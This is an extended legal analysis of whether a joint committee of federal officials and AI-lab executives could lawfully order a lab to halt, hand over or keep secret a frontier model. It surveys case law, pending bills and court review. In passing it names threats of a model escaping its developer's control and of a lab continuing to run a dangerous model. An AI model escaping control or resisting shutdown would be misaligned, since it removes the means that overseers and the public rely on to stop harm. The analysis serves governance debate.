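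Oklahoma and other challengers asked the Supreme Court in May 2026 to review the Sixth Circuit's ruling (*Oklahoma v. United States*, 2026, Supreme Court docket). The government's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) described the Authority as a body that proposes rules and assists the FTC. Unless the Supreme Court settles the conflict, a joint committee with its own enforcement powers could be lawful in Ohio and unlawful in Texas.

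Stockbrokers have worked under a similar system for decades. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, disciplines them under the SEC's supervision. Duncan thought FINRA's position was stronger because the SEC can enforce the securities laws itself, remove FINRA's directors and withdraw its role as a regulator. But he expressly left open whether FINRA is constitutional. In a 2024 case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

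The *Alpine* ruling matters for order C. Expulsion can put a brokerage out of business before any official reviews the case. An order to stop a training run could make a rival lose its position at the frontier just as quickly, and a review a month later would not restore it.

### When a competitor votes on order C

Order C also raises a due process problem, since it is unfair for people to regulate a business they compete with. For example, a 2008 law required the Federal Railroad Administration and Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, to write joint performance standards for passenger trains, and let an arbitrator decide if they couldn't agree. Freight railroads, which own most of the track, fought the law in court for years, arguing that Amtrak was helping to regulate them for its own benefit.

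The case went through several stages:

- In 2013 the D.C. Circuit treated Amtrak as a private company and struck the arrangement down as private delegation.
- In 2015 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak counts as part of the government for this purpose, and sent the case back.
- In 2016 the D.C. Circuit struck the arrangement down again. It held that due process forbids giving a self-interested company regulatory power over its competitors, whether or not the company is governmental. The arbitrator's appointment was also invalid.
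- In 2018 the D.C. Circuit decided that removing the arbitrator was enough, because the agency could then refuse any standard it disliked.

This D.C. Circuit ruling is probably the closest courts have come to judging a joint committee. The court accepted that a company with a stake in the outcome can help write a rule, provided the government can always reject it. The officials on the ten-seat committee have no such veto, because one official and five executives can pass an order.

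An older case suggests that giving lab executives government titles wouldn't resolve their conflict of interest. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), an Alabama licensing board of independent optometrists was about to decide whether optometrists employed by a corporation could keep their licenses. The board was a state agency, but its members stood to gain customers if their competitors lost. The Supreme Court agreed with the lower court that this financial interest disqualified them.

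The horse owners made a similar argument in the Fifth Circuit and lost. The racing statute bars people with a financial interest in the regulated horses from the Authority's board, and the owners had produced little evidence of self-dealing. A rival lab would have better evidence, because the executives' shares in OpenBrain would be on record and might rise in value as soon as the rival stopped training.

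### Is the committee itself part of the government?

Courts must decide whether a body is public or private before choosing between the Appointments Clause and the private delegation rule. The usual test comes from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment applied to Amtrak. Under that test, a corporation is part of the government for constitutional purposes if the government created it by special law to pursue governmental objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

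The ten-seat example falls just short of this test, because five seats out of ten are not a majority. A committee created by a contract amendment, as in *AI 2027*, would also lack the special law the test requires. But *Lebron* is about corporations. If the President set up the committee inside the Commerce Department, a court would probably treat it as part of the department. The Supreme Court also looked past formal labels in the 2015 Amtrak case and considered how much control the government had in practice.

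Relabeling the committee as governmental or private would not help the executives much. They need proper appointments to serve on a governmental committee, and a private one has to work under an agency that can overrule it.

The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that anyone who holds a continuing position with significant federal power is an officer, whether their employer is public or private, because otherwise the government could avoid the clause by forming a company. The Justice Department took a similar position in a 2007 opinion. Duncan answered that *Lebron* binds lower courts and that the private delegation rule already prevents this kind of evasion. Cato's reading fits the words of *Buckley* better, but for now a lab's lawyers would have to plan for both readings.

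### Executives as government employees

The government could try to solve these problems by properly appointing the executives to part-time federal posts. They would then be accountable to the President, who could dismiss them.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court made the President's power to remove officials very broad in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without giving any of the reasons the FTC's statute requires. Six justices held that this protection against removal was unconstitutional and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it. People who exercise executive power on the President's behalf must now be removable at will. The majority left open whether this applies to the Federal Reserve and to some specialized courts.

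A company therefore couldn't secure its five seats by asking Congress to give its representatives fixed terms. The President could dismiss two executives the day before a vote he expected to lose. He could dismiss the officials too. The FTC commissioners who supervise the horse-racing Authority also no longer have protected terms, so the President ultimately controls that supervision.

The reasoning in *Slaughter* is hard to reconcile with any binding vote. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that most early state governors could act only with the consent of a council, and that the framers rejected that model. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". A President who had to keep a model running because he had lost a 6–4 vote would be in much the same position as those governors. Half of the people outvoting him might also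 work for the company, which was not true of the FTC's commissioners.

A federal post would also bring the executives under 18 U.S.C. § 208, a criminal conflict-of-interest law. It forbids executive branch employees from taking part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that affects their own financial interests or those of an organization they work for. It covers part-timers, including "special government employees", whom the government expects to need for no more than 130 days a year. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if willful.

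General discussion of AI policy is usually too broad to be a particular matter. Orders A and C each concern a specific company, so an OpenBrain executive with a government post could not vote on either. The statute also covers recommendations and advice, so it would bar even an advisory vote.

Officials can grant waivers for conflicts of interest. One kind requires a finding that the person's financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. David Sacks, who kept his venture capital firm while he was a part-time White House adviser, received waivers for his AI and cryptocurrency interests. That finding would be very hard to make for a chief executive whose fortune consists mainly of shares in the lab. A more generous waiver is available when the government decides it needs someone's expertise despite the conflict, but Congress limited it to members of advisory committees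 under FACA.

The five officials must also follow § 208. An official who owned shares in OpenBrain, or was negotiating for a job there, would have to stay out of the vote or get a waiver.

### Counting the 6–4 vote twice

Suppose the committee votes 6–4 for order C, with all five executives and one official in favor. The officials alone would have rejected the order 4–1, so the company's votes secured an order against a competitor. This conflicts with nearly every rule above, because nobody properly appointed the executives, no agency could stop them, and they stood to gain from the result.

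Suppose all five officials and one executive vote for an order. The officials alone would have passed it 5–0, so the government clearly wanted it. The same is true of any 6–4 vote with at least three officials in the majority.

The five officials still need at least one executive's vote to reach six, which in effect gives the executives a joint veto. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), where a federal inspection scheme applied to a tobacco market only if two-thirds of the growers voted for it. The Court saw the vote as a condition that Congress had placed on its own regulation. A rival could hardly complain about the executives' veto, since it gave the rival one more chance to escape the order. The President would have more reason to object, because after *Slaughter* he could argue that private persons may not block his officials.

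The rival might still argue that the executives' participation tainted the proceedings. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the Supreme Court threw out a state court's unanimous decision because one judge should have stepped aside, even though his vote had not decided the outcome. That rule applies to judges, and a court might not extend it to a committee that makes general policy. A court would have more reason to extend it if the committee had decided that a particular rival had broken a safety rule.

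The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, looks much like the ten-seat example. It has twelve voting seats. Seven belong to Senate-confirmed Federal Reserve governors, and five to presidents of regional Reserve Banks, whose shares private banks own. Members of Congress challenged the arrangement in the 1980s, but the D.C. Circuit declined to rule on its constitutionality. The governors have a majority when all their seats are full, and they must approve each bank president's appointment. No serving executive of a commercial bank has a vote. A joint committee that copied those features would be legally safer, though it could not count on the special treatment the Supreme Court may allow the Federal Reserve.

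### Advising or deciding

The lab executives can keep their votes if the committee only advises, but then its votes bind nobody. A committee that makes binding decisions needs different members.

| | The committee advises | The committee decides |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's members? | The company can, if the committee meets FACA's conditions | The President, a court or a department head |
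| Can they vote on a rival? | Yes, as representatives of their company | Almost certainly not |
| Can the President remove them? | Yes, unless a statute protects their seats | Yes, and a statute can't prevent it |
| What does a 6–4 vote do? | Nothing until an official acts | Binds outsiders, if a statute says so and a principal officer can overrule it |

In the advisory column, "representatives" means committee members who speak for an industry. Federal ethics rules distinguish them from members who give the government their own independent judgment. Representatives aren't government employees, so § 208 doesn't apply to them. They lose that status if they start making decisions for the government.

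A deciding committee could include retired engineers, academics or former executives who had sold their shares. Members of Congress could not serve on it, because separate constitutional limits apply to them. Such a committee might make better decisions about safety, but it would not serve the purpose of a joint committee, which was to give the company a share of the power.

### An official who signs

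The usual solution is for the committee to recommend an order and an official to sign it, which works well formally. In *Consumers' Research*, the challengers complained that the FCC simply accepted the private company's figures, but the Supreme Court was satisfied that the FCC could revise them and that they had no effect without its approval.

But the signature has to represent a real decision. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency can't hand its decisions to outsiders unless Congress has clearly allowed it. Agencies may ask outsiders for facts and advice, but they may not "rubber-stamp" the answer. A contract obliging the Secretary of Commerce to sign whatever the committee approved would therefore fail, as would a rule putting order C into effect if he hadn't objected within an hour.

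Cases are harder when the Secretary is legally free to refuse a recommendation but has no practical way to judge it. The Supreme Court observed that forecasting a telephone fund is mostly arithmetic, but deciding whether a rival's model is about to become dangerous requires difficult technical judgments, and OpenBrain's executives might control most of the evidence. To make his approval defensible, the Secretary would need his own technical staff, the rival's account and a written explanation that didn't simply copy the committee's. In an emergency he might have a day for all this, so a short-term order followed by a full review would probably be safer than a permanent one.

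The Secretary would still need a statute that allows the order, and he could say no. If he was one of the four officials who voted against order C, the rival would keep training even though the executives had won 6–4.

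## What Congress could enact, and how it could check a committee

Congress could give the Secretary of Commerce the power needed for order C, or create a whole committee by statute. The Constitution would still prevent Congress from letting a lab's executives cast binding votes against a rival. Granting such a power would also be easier than taking it back, because the President can veto a repeal.

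### What a statute would need

A law creating the committee would have to settle at least seven things:

- **Purpose.** A defined danger, such as an AI attack on a power grid, tells officials when they may act and gives judges a way to test an order.
- **Powers.** Each test order needs its own grant. A power to block a model's release would not cover Agent-4, which OpenBrain used only internally.
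- **Membership.** The law must say who appoints the voters and which official can overrule them.
- **Duties of the company.** The lab would have to let evaluators examine its models, report accidents and maintain a working way to shut a model down.
- **Funding.** With annual appropriations, the committee depends on Congress every year. Fees from labs would make it more independent.
- **Review.** A lab needs a hearing and a route to court. For order B the law should also say how the government will pay for the weights.
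- **End date.** If the committee's powers expire, the President has to ask Congress to renew them.

### Three earlier designs

#### The Atomic Energy Commission

The President nominated the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took over the atomic bomb program, and the Senate confirmed them. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, only the Commission could own fissionable material or, apart from small research facilities, the plants that produced it. Companies such as General Electric ran plants under contract but had no vote on the Commission.

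The armed forces had no vote either, but Congress gave them a Military Liaison Committee, which the Commission had to consult and keep informed about military uses of atomic energy. If the committee's members objected to a decision, they could appeal to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, and either Secretary could take the matter to the President, whose decision was final.

In late 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission split 3–2 against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The Commission had wide legal powers, but its vote on this question was only advisory, and President Truman ordered the work in January 1950.

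A similar law for AI could support all four test orders. If the government owned the most capable models and the data centers that trained them, it could switch a model off, keep the weights and forbid private training. It would also owe the labs a huge amount in compensation. Lab executives could have a role like the Military Liaison Committee's, with the right to be consulted and to appeal to the President. That would give them influence without giving private parties government power.

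#### Comsat

The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 created Comsat, a private, profit-making company, to build an international satellite network. Its board had fifteen directors. The President named three with the Senate's consent, telephone and telegraph companies elected six, and the other shareholders elected six.

Comsat is the best precedent for a board on which officials' nominees and company representatives vote together. Its directors exercised the company's powers, so the private members needed no federal appointment. A similar board at an AI company could stop the company's own model or give the model's weights to the government, but it would have no authority over a rival. Order C would become an internal decision only if the rival merged into the same company, roughly as the trailing labs do in *AI 2027*.

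#### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, after the financial crisis. It has ten voting seats, like the committee in the running example, but federal officials hold all of them. The Treasury Secretary chairs it and votes alongside the heads of eight financial agencies and an independent insurance expert whom the Senate confirms. Five other members, including three state regulators, can only advise.

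The Financial Stability Oversight Council can put a large financial company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Two-thirds of the voting members must agree, including the Treasury Secretary, so a 6–4 vote would fail. If two-thirds of the voting members approve, the Federal Reserve can also make a company that poses a "grave threat" to financial stability end some of its activities or, as a last resort, sell assets.

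These powers would suit orders A and C. Lab executives could take nonvoting seats, where they could explain the technology without voting on decisions about competitors. But a large majority doesn't guarantee that a decision will survive in court. The Council voted 9–1 in 2014 to put the insurer MetLife under supervision, and a federal judge threw out the decision in 2016, partly because the Council had ignored the cost to the company.

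| Design | Who votes | Order A | Order B | Order C | Order D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Five confirmed commissioners | Yes | Yes, through government ownership | Yes | Yes, with similar secrecy rules |
| Comsat | Directors, mostly chosen by shareholders | Its own models only | Its own models only | Only if the rival joins | Ordinary company confidentiality |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council | Ten federal officials | Yes | No | Yes | No |

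### The committee Congress has already created

Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the military services, several under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief AI officer, according to the statutory text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

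The committee must write a policy for how the Pentagon evaluates, adopts and governs AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence. It must also forecast how the technology will develop, study what adversaries are doing and examine how people could override AI systems. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Its authority ends on December 31, 2027.

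Every member named in section 1535 is a Pentagon official. The Secretary can also add representatives of "innovation centers" in the defense innovation ecosystem. The act defines an innovation ecosystem to include private institutions, so someone from outside government might be able to join. That would hardly make the committee a joint one, because the section covers the Pentagon's own policy and gives no power over what a lab does.

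Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public information by June 30 on whether the committee existed or had met. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either, and it provides no dedicated staff or budget. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues worry that busy senior members will hand the work to subordinates, who will write the report and put off the difficult disagreements.

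### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. Section 8 of *The FRONTIER Act* (US House, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, this means a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model's help with certain weapons, from a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or from the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

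An order would work like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary decision and issues a provisional order. He can skip advance notice if the danger is too urgent.
2. The order takes effect when the lab receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The lab has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
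4. He can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written findings. Each renewal needs new findings.

A violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so OpenBrain could not avoid an order against Agent-4 by training a successor that way.

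The bill would therefore provide most of order A. It would support order C if the rival's own model presented an imminent risk, but not if officials only wanted the rival's computing power. It wouldn't give the government any weights, so it would provide nothing for order B. It would fit badly with order D, because the Secretary would have to publish final orders, with some redactions, and send every order to four congressional committees within three days. A provisional order could stay unpublished, but the bill wouldn't prevent the lab from announcing it.

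The bill would not create a joint committee, and section 8 could undermine one based on a contract. That section would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose five officials and one executive voted to stop Agent-4 because of such a risk. OpenBrain could argue that the officials had acted outside section 8 and that their order was unenforceable. The government would answer that OpenBrain had agreed to obey the committee, and section 8 doesn't clearly resolve that dispute. It would more clearly prevent Commerce from repeating the June export control letter because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

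By November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan was rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and require audits and disclosures when AI systems help build their successors.

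### Other proposals to review or halt models

Anthropic has its own draft bill, with a similar definition of catastrophic harm. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act under the bill, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Labs would be better protected from a mistaken order, but a dangerous model could keep running while officials tried to persuade the judge.

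In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a "duty of care" that would require labs to take reasonable precautions. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test models. The senators were also debating a role for federal courts in blocking releases. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29.

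Several bills concern a "kill switch". The AI Kill Switch Act would require labs to maintain a way to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave that decision to the company. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent on September 16, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first.

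The proposal closest to order B is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Labs would have to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing program before release, and the department could ask for the weights. The department would also have to draw up options for managing superintelligence, including possible nationalization. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that a year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

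Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act is more like Comsat. It would require AI company boards to include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). To be lawful, each approval would probably have to be an act of Congress that the President could veto.

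| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Private draft |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | The government, perhaps with court involvement | Talks stalled in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced in July |
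| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Blocked from fast passage in September |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department, by withholding clearance for release | Introduced in 2025; not enacted |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through a ban and a pause | Introduced in September |
| National AI Charter Act | A new federal authority, for high-risk systems | Framework, not yet a bill |

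None of these would give a lab's executives a vote on federal orders. Bills that Congress hasn't passed will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on December 4 about which ideas could become law, or whether a federal law should override state rules.

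The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 could move sooner, because Congress has passed one every year for 65 years. The House passed its bill in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its version, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), so negotiators were likely to work informally from the House bill and a Senate committee's draft. The drafts cover autonomous weapons, AI purchasing and reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon. In November, lawmakers from both parties also wanted to add limits on chip exports to China. These provisions would change what the Pentagon and chip sellers do, but wouldn't let officials halt an American lab's model.

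### Complaints from Congress

Some legislators complained in 2026 that the President was making AI policy without them. Trahan said the Super Intelligence Force lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress, Hindustan Times reported. Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether the force would produce real protections or publicity.

The four House members who questioned the June export controls had a stronger legal complaint, because theirs concerned a process required by statute, whereas the President doesn't need Congress's permission to ask his own officials for a report. Congress also did much to sideline itself. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that another Republican objection blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill within weeks of Paul's objection to Kennedy's bill.

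### Checks that need no new regulator

#### Money

Congress can forbid officials to spend public money on a committee, and a broadly worded ban could cover even the time they spend in meetings. In 2011 Congress barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral dealings with China. The office's director met Chinese officials anyway, and congressional auditors found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on staff and other costs. The Justice Department argued that the ban unconstitutionally interfered with diplomacy. That argument would be weaker if the President used it to defend a committee that regulates an American company.

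Current government funding runs out on December 11, 2026, so Congress could put such a ban in the next spending bill. But if the company paid for the committee's staff and computers, the ban would affect only the officials' participation.

#### Subpoenas and reports

Democrats will control both houses from January, including the committees that issue most subpoenas. Lau and colleagues report that the party plans to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A congressional committee could demand the minutes of a 6–4 vote by the joint committee from both the company and the government.

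Subpoenaing companies may be quicker, but the President can obstruct it. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T's records of warrantless national security wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The appeals court in Washington made the subcommittee and the department negotiate and, when they failed to agree, set out a limited procedure for inspecting the records. Subpoenas to officials can be slower still. The House demanded testimony from former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and got it in June 2021.

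Requiring regular reports avoids some of these fights. The 1946 Act required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep a special committee of nine senators and nine representatives "fully and currently informed". Senator Chris Van Hollen has backed a similar two-house committee for AI, but in December he lost his challenge to Chuck Schumer for the Democratic leadership.

Order D would be especially hard to maintain once members of Congress knew the secret. The Constitution protects what they say in legislative proceedings, so a senator who read the Agent-4 memo aloud at a hearing could not be prosecuted for it. Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers aloud at a hearing in 1971.

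#### Confirmation

The Senate can reject a nominee or delay confirmation until officials answer its questions, but this would give it little control over the committee in the ten-seat example. The President could fill the five government seats with people the Senate has already confirmed to other posts, and the company would choose the other five. Congress would need a new statute to require separate confirmation for each seat. Even the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary appoint the under secretary for AI security without a Senate vote.

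### Why Congress can't keep a vote

Congress could create the committee but could not keep a veto over its decisions, because the Supreme Court ruled out such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress had let either house cancel the Attorney General's decision to allow a person to stay in the country, and the House canceled Jagdish Chadha's permission. The Court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President.

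Congress can't get around *Chadha* by giving the decision to an official it controls. Congress had given the Comptroller General, the head of its auditing agency, power to determine automatic budget cuts. The Court struck this down in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) because Congress could remove him, and an official who answers to Congress may not carry out the laws.

The closest case to giving members of Congress seats on the committee concerned Washington's airports. In 1986 Congress agreed to lease them to a regional authority if the authority set up a review board of nine members of Congress, with a veto over major decisions. The members supposedly served as individuals who used the airports. In 1991 the Supreme Court rejected the arrangement 6–3. It reasoned that an agent of Congress couldn't hold the veto if it was executive power, and that Congress had skipped the required procedure if it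 was legislative power.

Giving members of Congress nonvoting seats might also be unconstitutional. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit held that Congress couldn't place its own officers on the Federal Election Commission, even as nonvoting members. Two senators on the ten-seat committee would face the same objection.

Congress can still require notice and a delay before an order takes effect, as it does for large foreign arms sales. A 30-day wait might work for transferring weights under order B, but an order to shut down a model that was attacking a hospital could not wait that long.

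### Two-thirds to undo

After *Chadha*, Congress usually needs the President's signature to end a power it has given him. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the two houses could originally end an emergency on their own. Congress replaced that procedure in 1985 with a joint resolution, which the President can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248–181 vote to override fell short of two-thirds.

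The party split in the next Congress would also make this hard. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass a repeal through the House on their own, but would need four more senators to overcome a filibuster. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need about 31 representatives and 11 senators from outside the party.

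Congress does better when it attaches its demands to something the President needs. In January 2021 it overrode Trump's veto of the annual defense bill with large majorities in both houses. Putting an end date on the committee's powers would give Congress an even stronger position. If they expired every year, as the Defense Production Act's compulsory powers nearly do now, either house could end them by refusing to pass a renewal.

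## How courts could review the committee's decisions

A lab that objects to an order can sue without waiting for two-thirds of Congress to act, and a single federal judge can suspend the order within days. Suppose the ten-seat committee votes 6–4 for order C, and the Secretary of Commerce then uses the Defense Production Act's allocation power to make a rival lab stop a training run. The rival must show that the court can hear its complaint before a judge will consider whether the order is lawful.

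### Who has standing

Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with "standing", which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could put right. The rival has lost a training run, so it qualifies easily. OpenBrain would too if officials made it switch off Agent-4 against its will. Other people's chances vary:

| Plaintiff | Possible injury | Standing? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer or supplier | Lost service or lost sales | Probably, if the government's order caused the loss |
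| Employee | A ban on speaking, or removal from a project | Yes, but not just for disagreeing with the decision |
| Member of the public | Fear of what the model might do | Probably not |
| Member of the public who wants records | Refusal of papers that FACA makes public | Yes, but only to get the papers |
| Member of Congress | Loss of influence over policy | No |

Suppliers could cite *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules that applied only to carmakers, because more electric cars would predictably reduce fuel sales. For members of Congress, the main case is *Raines v. Byrd* (1997). Six members had voted against a law that let the President cancel individual spending items, and the Court wouldn't let them sue just because the law weakened their votes.

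An order to stop a model is much easier to challenge in court than a decision to keep it running. After a vote to keep using Agent-4, as in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, nobody receives an order to challenge. A neighbor of the data center who sued out of fear would have to overcome *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to government surveillance because the harm the plaintiffs feared was too speculative. Judges also generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case brought by prisoners facing execution who had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against lethal injection drugs.

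### Finding something to challenge

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 lets anyone harmed by an agency's action challenge it in court. The action must be "final", meaning that the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences. The committee's vote has no legal consequences until an official acts on it, so the rival would sue over the Secretary's order. The DPA exempts its regulations from the APA's procedures for writing rules but not from the APA's provisions on court review. That puts the rival in a better position to sue than a lab that receives an export control letter.

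An action can be final without much formality. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Judge Lin treated Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic as final, even though he had announced it on social media. But she ruled against Anthropic on some claims involving agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures.

The government might try to avoid the APA by having the President sign the order. After the 1990 census, Massachusetts lost a House seat and sued over how the Commerce Department had counted federal employees overseas. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the department's count wasn't final because the President could still change it, and that the President isn't an agency under the APA. *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) applied the same reasoning to a body more like the joint committee. A commission had recommended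 closing the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, and the President had approved its list of closures. The Court held that the commission's report wasn't final, and that judges couldn't review how the President had used the discretion Congress gave him.

An official still has to enforce the President's order, and the rival can sue that official. When Truman seized the steel mills, for example, the companies sued his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer. But the rival might not be able to bring the APA's most useful claims, such as that the decision was unreasonable or that officials never explained it.

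Without the APA, the rival could claim that officials acted *ultra vires*, or beyond their powers. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) shows how rarely such claims succeed. Texas and a local landowner objected to a license to store nuclear waste in West Texas. They couldn't use the normal appeal because they had never become parties to the licensing case, so they argued that the commission had no power to grant the license. They lost 6–3. An ultra vires claim succeeds only if the agency acted entirely beyond its powers and against a "specific prohibition" in a statute. The Court quoted an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) reports that at least two legal experts thought the ruling might also make presidential actions harder to challenge.

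An argument that "allocate" doesn't include shutting down a training run would probably fail that test, because it is an ordinary dispute about what a statute means. A rated order that forced the rival's researchers to work for the government would be easier to challenge, since the DPA expressly excludes employment contracts from the power to issue such orders.

The rival must also choose the right court. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), two small businesses had persuaded a judge in Washington that the President's tariffs were unlawful. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed but ordered their case dismissed because it belonged in the Court of International Trade. The Supreme Court could still rule against the tariffs because other businesses and twelve states had sued there. If the committee were based on a contract, officials would argue that the dispute belonged in the Court of Federal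 Claims, which mostly awards money.

### Old statutes and new uses

The rival's best argument on the merits is that the DPA doesn't permit the order. Judges now decide that question themselves. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended their forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still leave some choices to officials. The DPA allows the President to allocate resources to the extent he "shall deem necessary or appropriate". A judge would therefore decide whether shutting down a training run counts as allocation, but would probably defer to officials on how much computing power the military needs.

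Courts also give more weight to an agency's reading of a statute if the agency has held it consistently. That would hurt the government in an export control case, if a court could hear one, because the Commerce Department told companies for years that remote use of software wasn't an export.

The rival could also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress. The Supreme Court relied on that doctrine in 2023 when it stopped President Biden from canceling $430 billion of student debt under a law that let officials "waive or modify" loan rules. In the tariff case, Chief Justice Roberts also stressed that no President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the half century since it was enacted. The rival could point out that the DPA is even older, and that no President has used it to stop a company from developing a product.

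The government would answer that one company's training run is a much smaller matter than student debt or world trade, and that the allocation power is explicitly broad. That argument would be weaker if the order covered every frontier lab.

Roberts's refusal to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine would help the rival, but he had no majority for that part of his opinion. The three dissenters would have exempted statutes on foreign affairs. *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes the doctrine as "more tenuous" after the tariff ruling. The rival's lawyers should probably begin with the ordinary meaning of "allocate", because that argument could also win over the three liberal justices.

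### When the government pays instead of giving the weights back

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. If a valid law authorizes the taking and the owner can sue for payment, courts generally won't stop the taking or order the property's return. A lab that wants its weights back under order B must therefore show that officials had no authority to take them, as the steel companies did to get their mills back.

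To be compensated for the weights, the lab would have to argue that officials had authority to take them, which is the opposite of what it would argue to get them back. The Court of Federal Claims generally compensates owners only for authorized takings. It also can't hear a claim if the plaintiff already has a suit over the same facts pending in another court. The lab has six years to sue for compensation, so it would probably try to get the weights back first.

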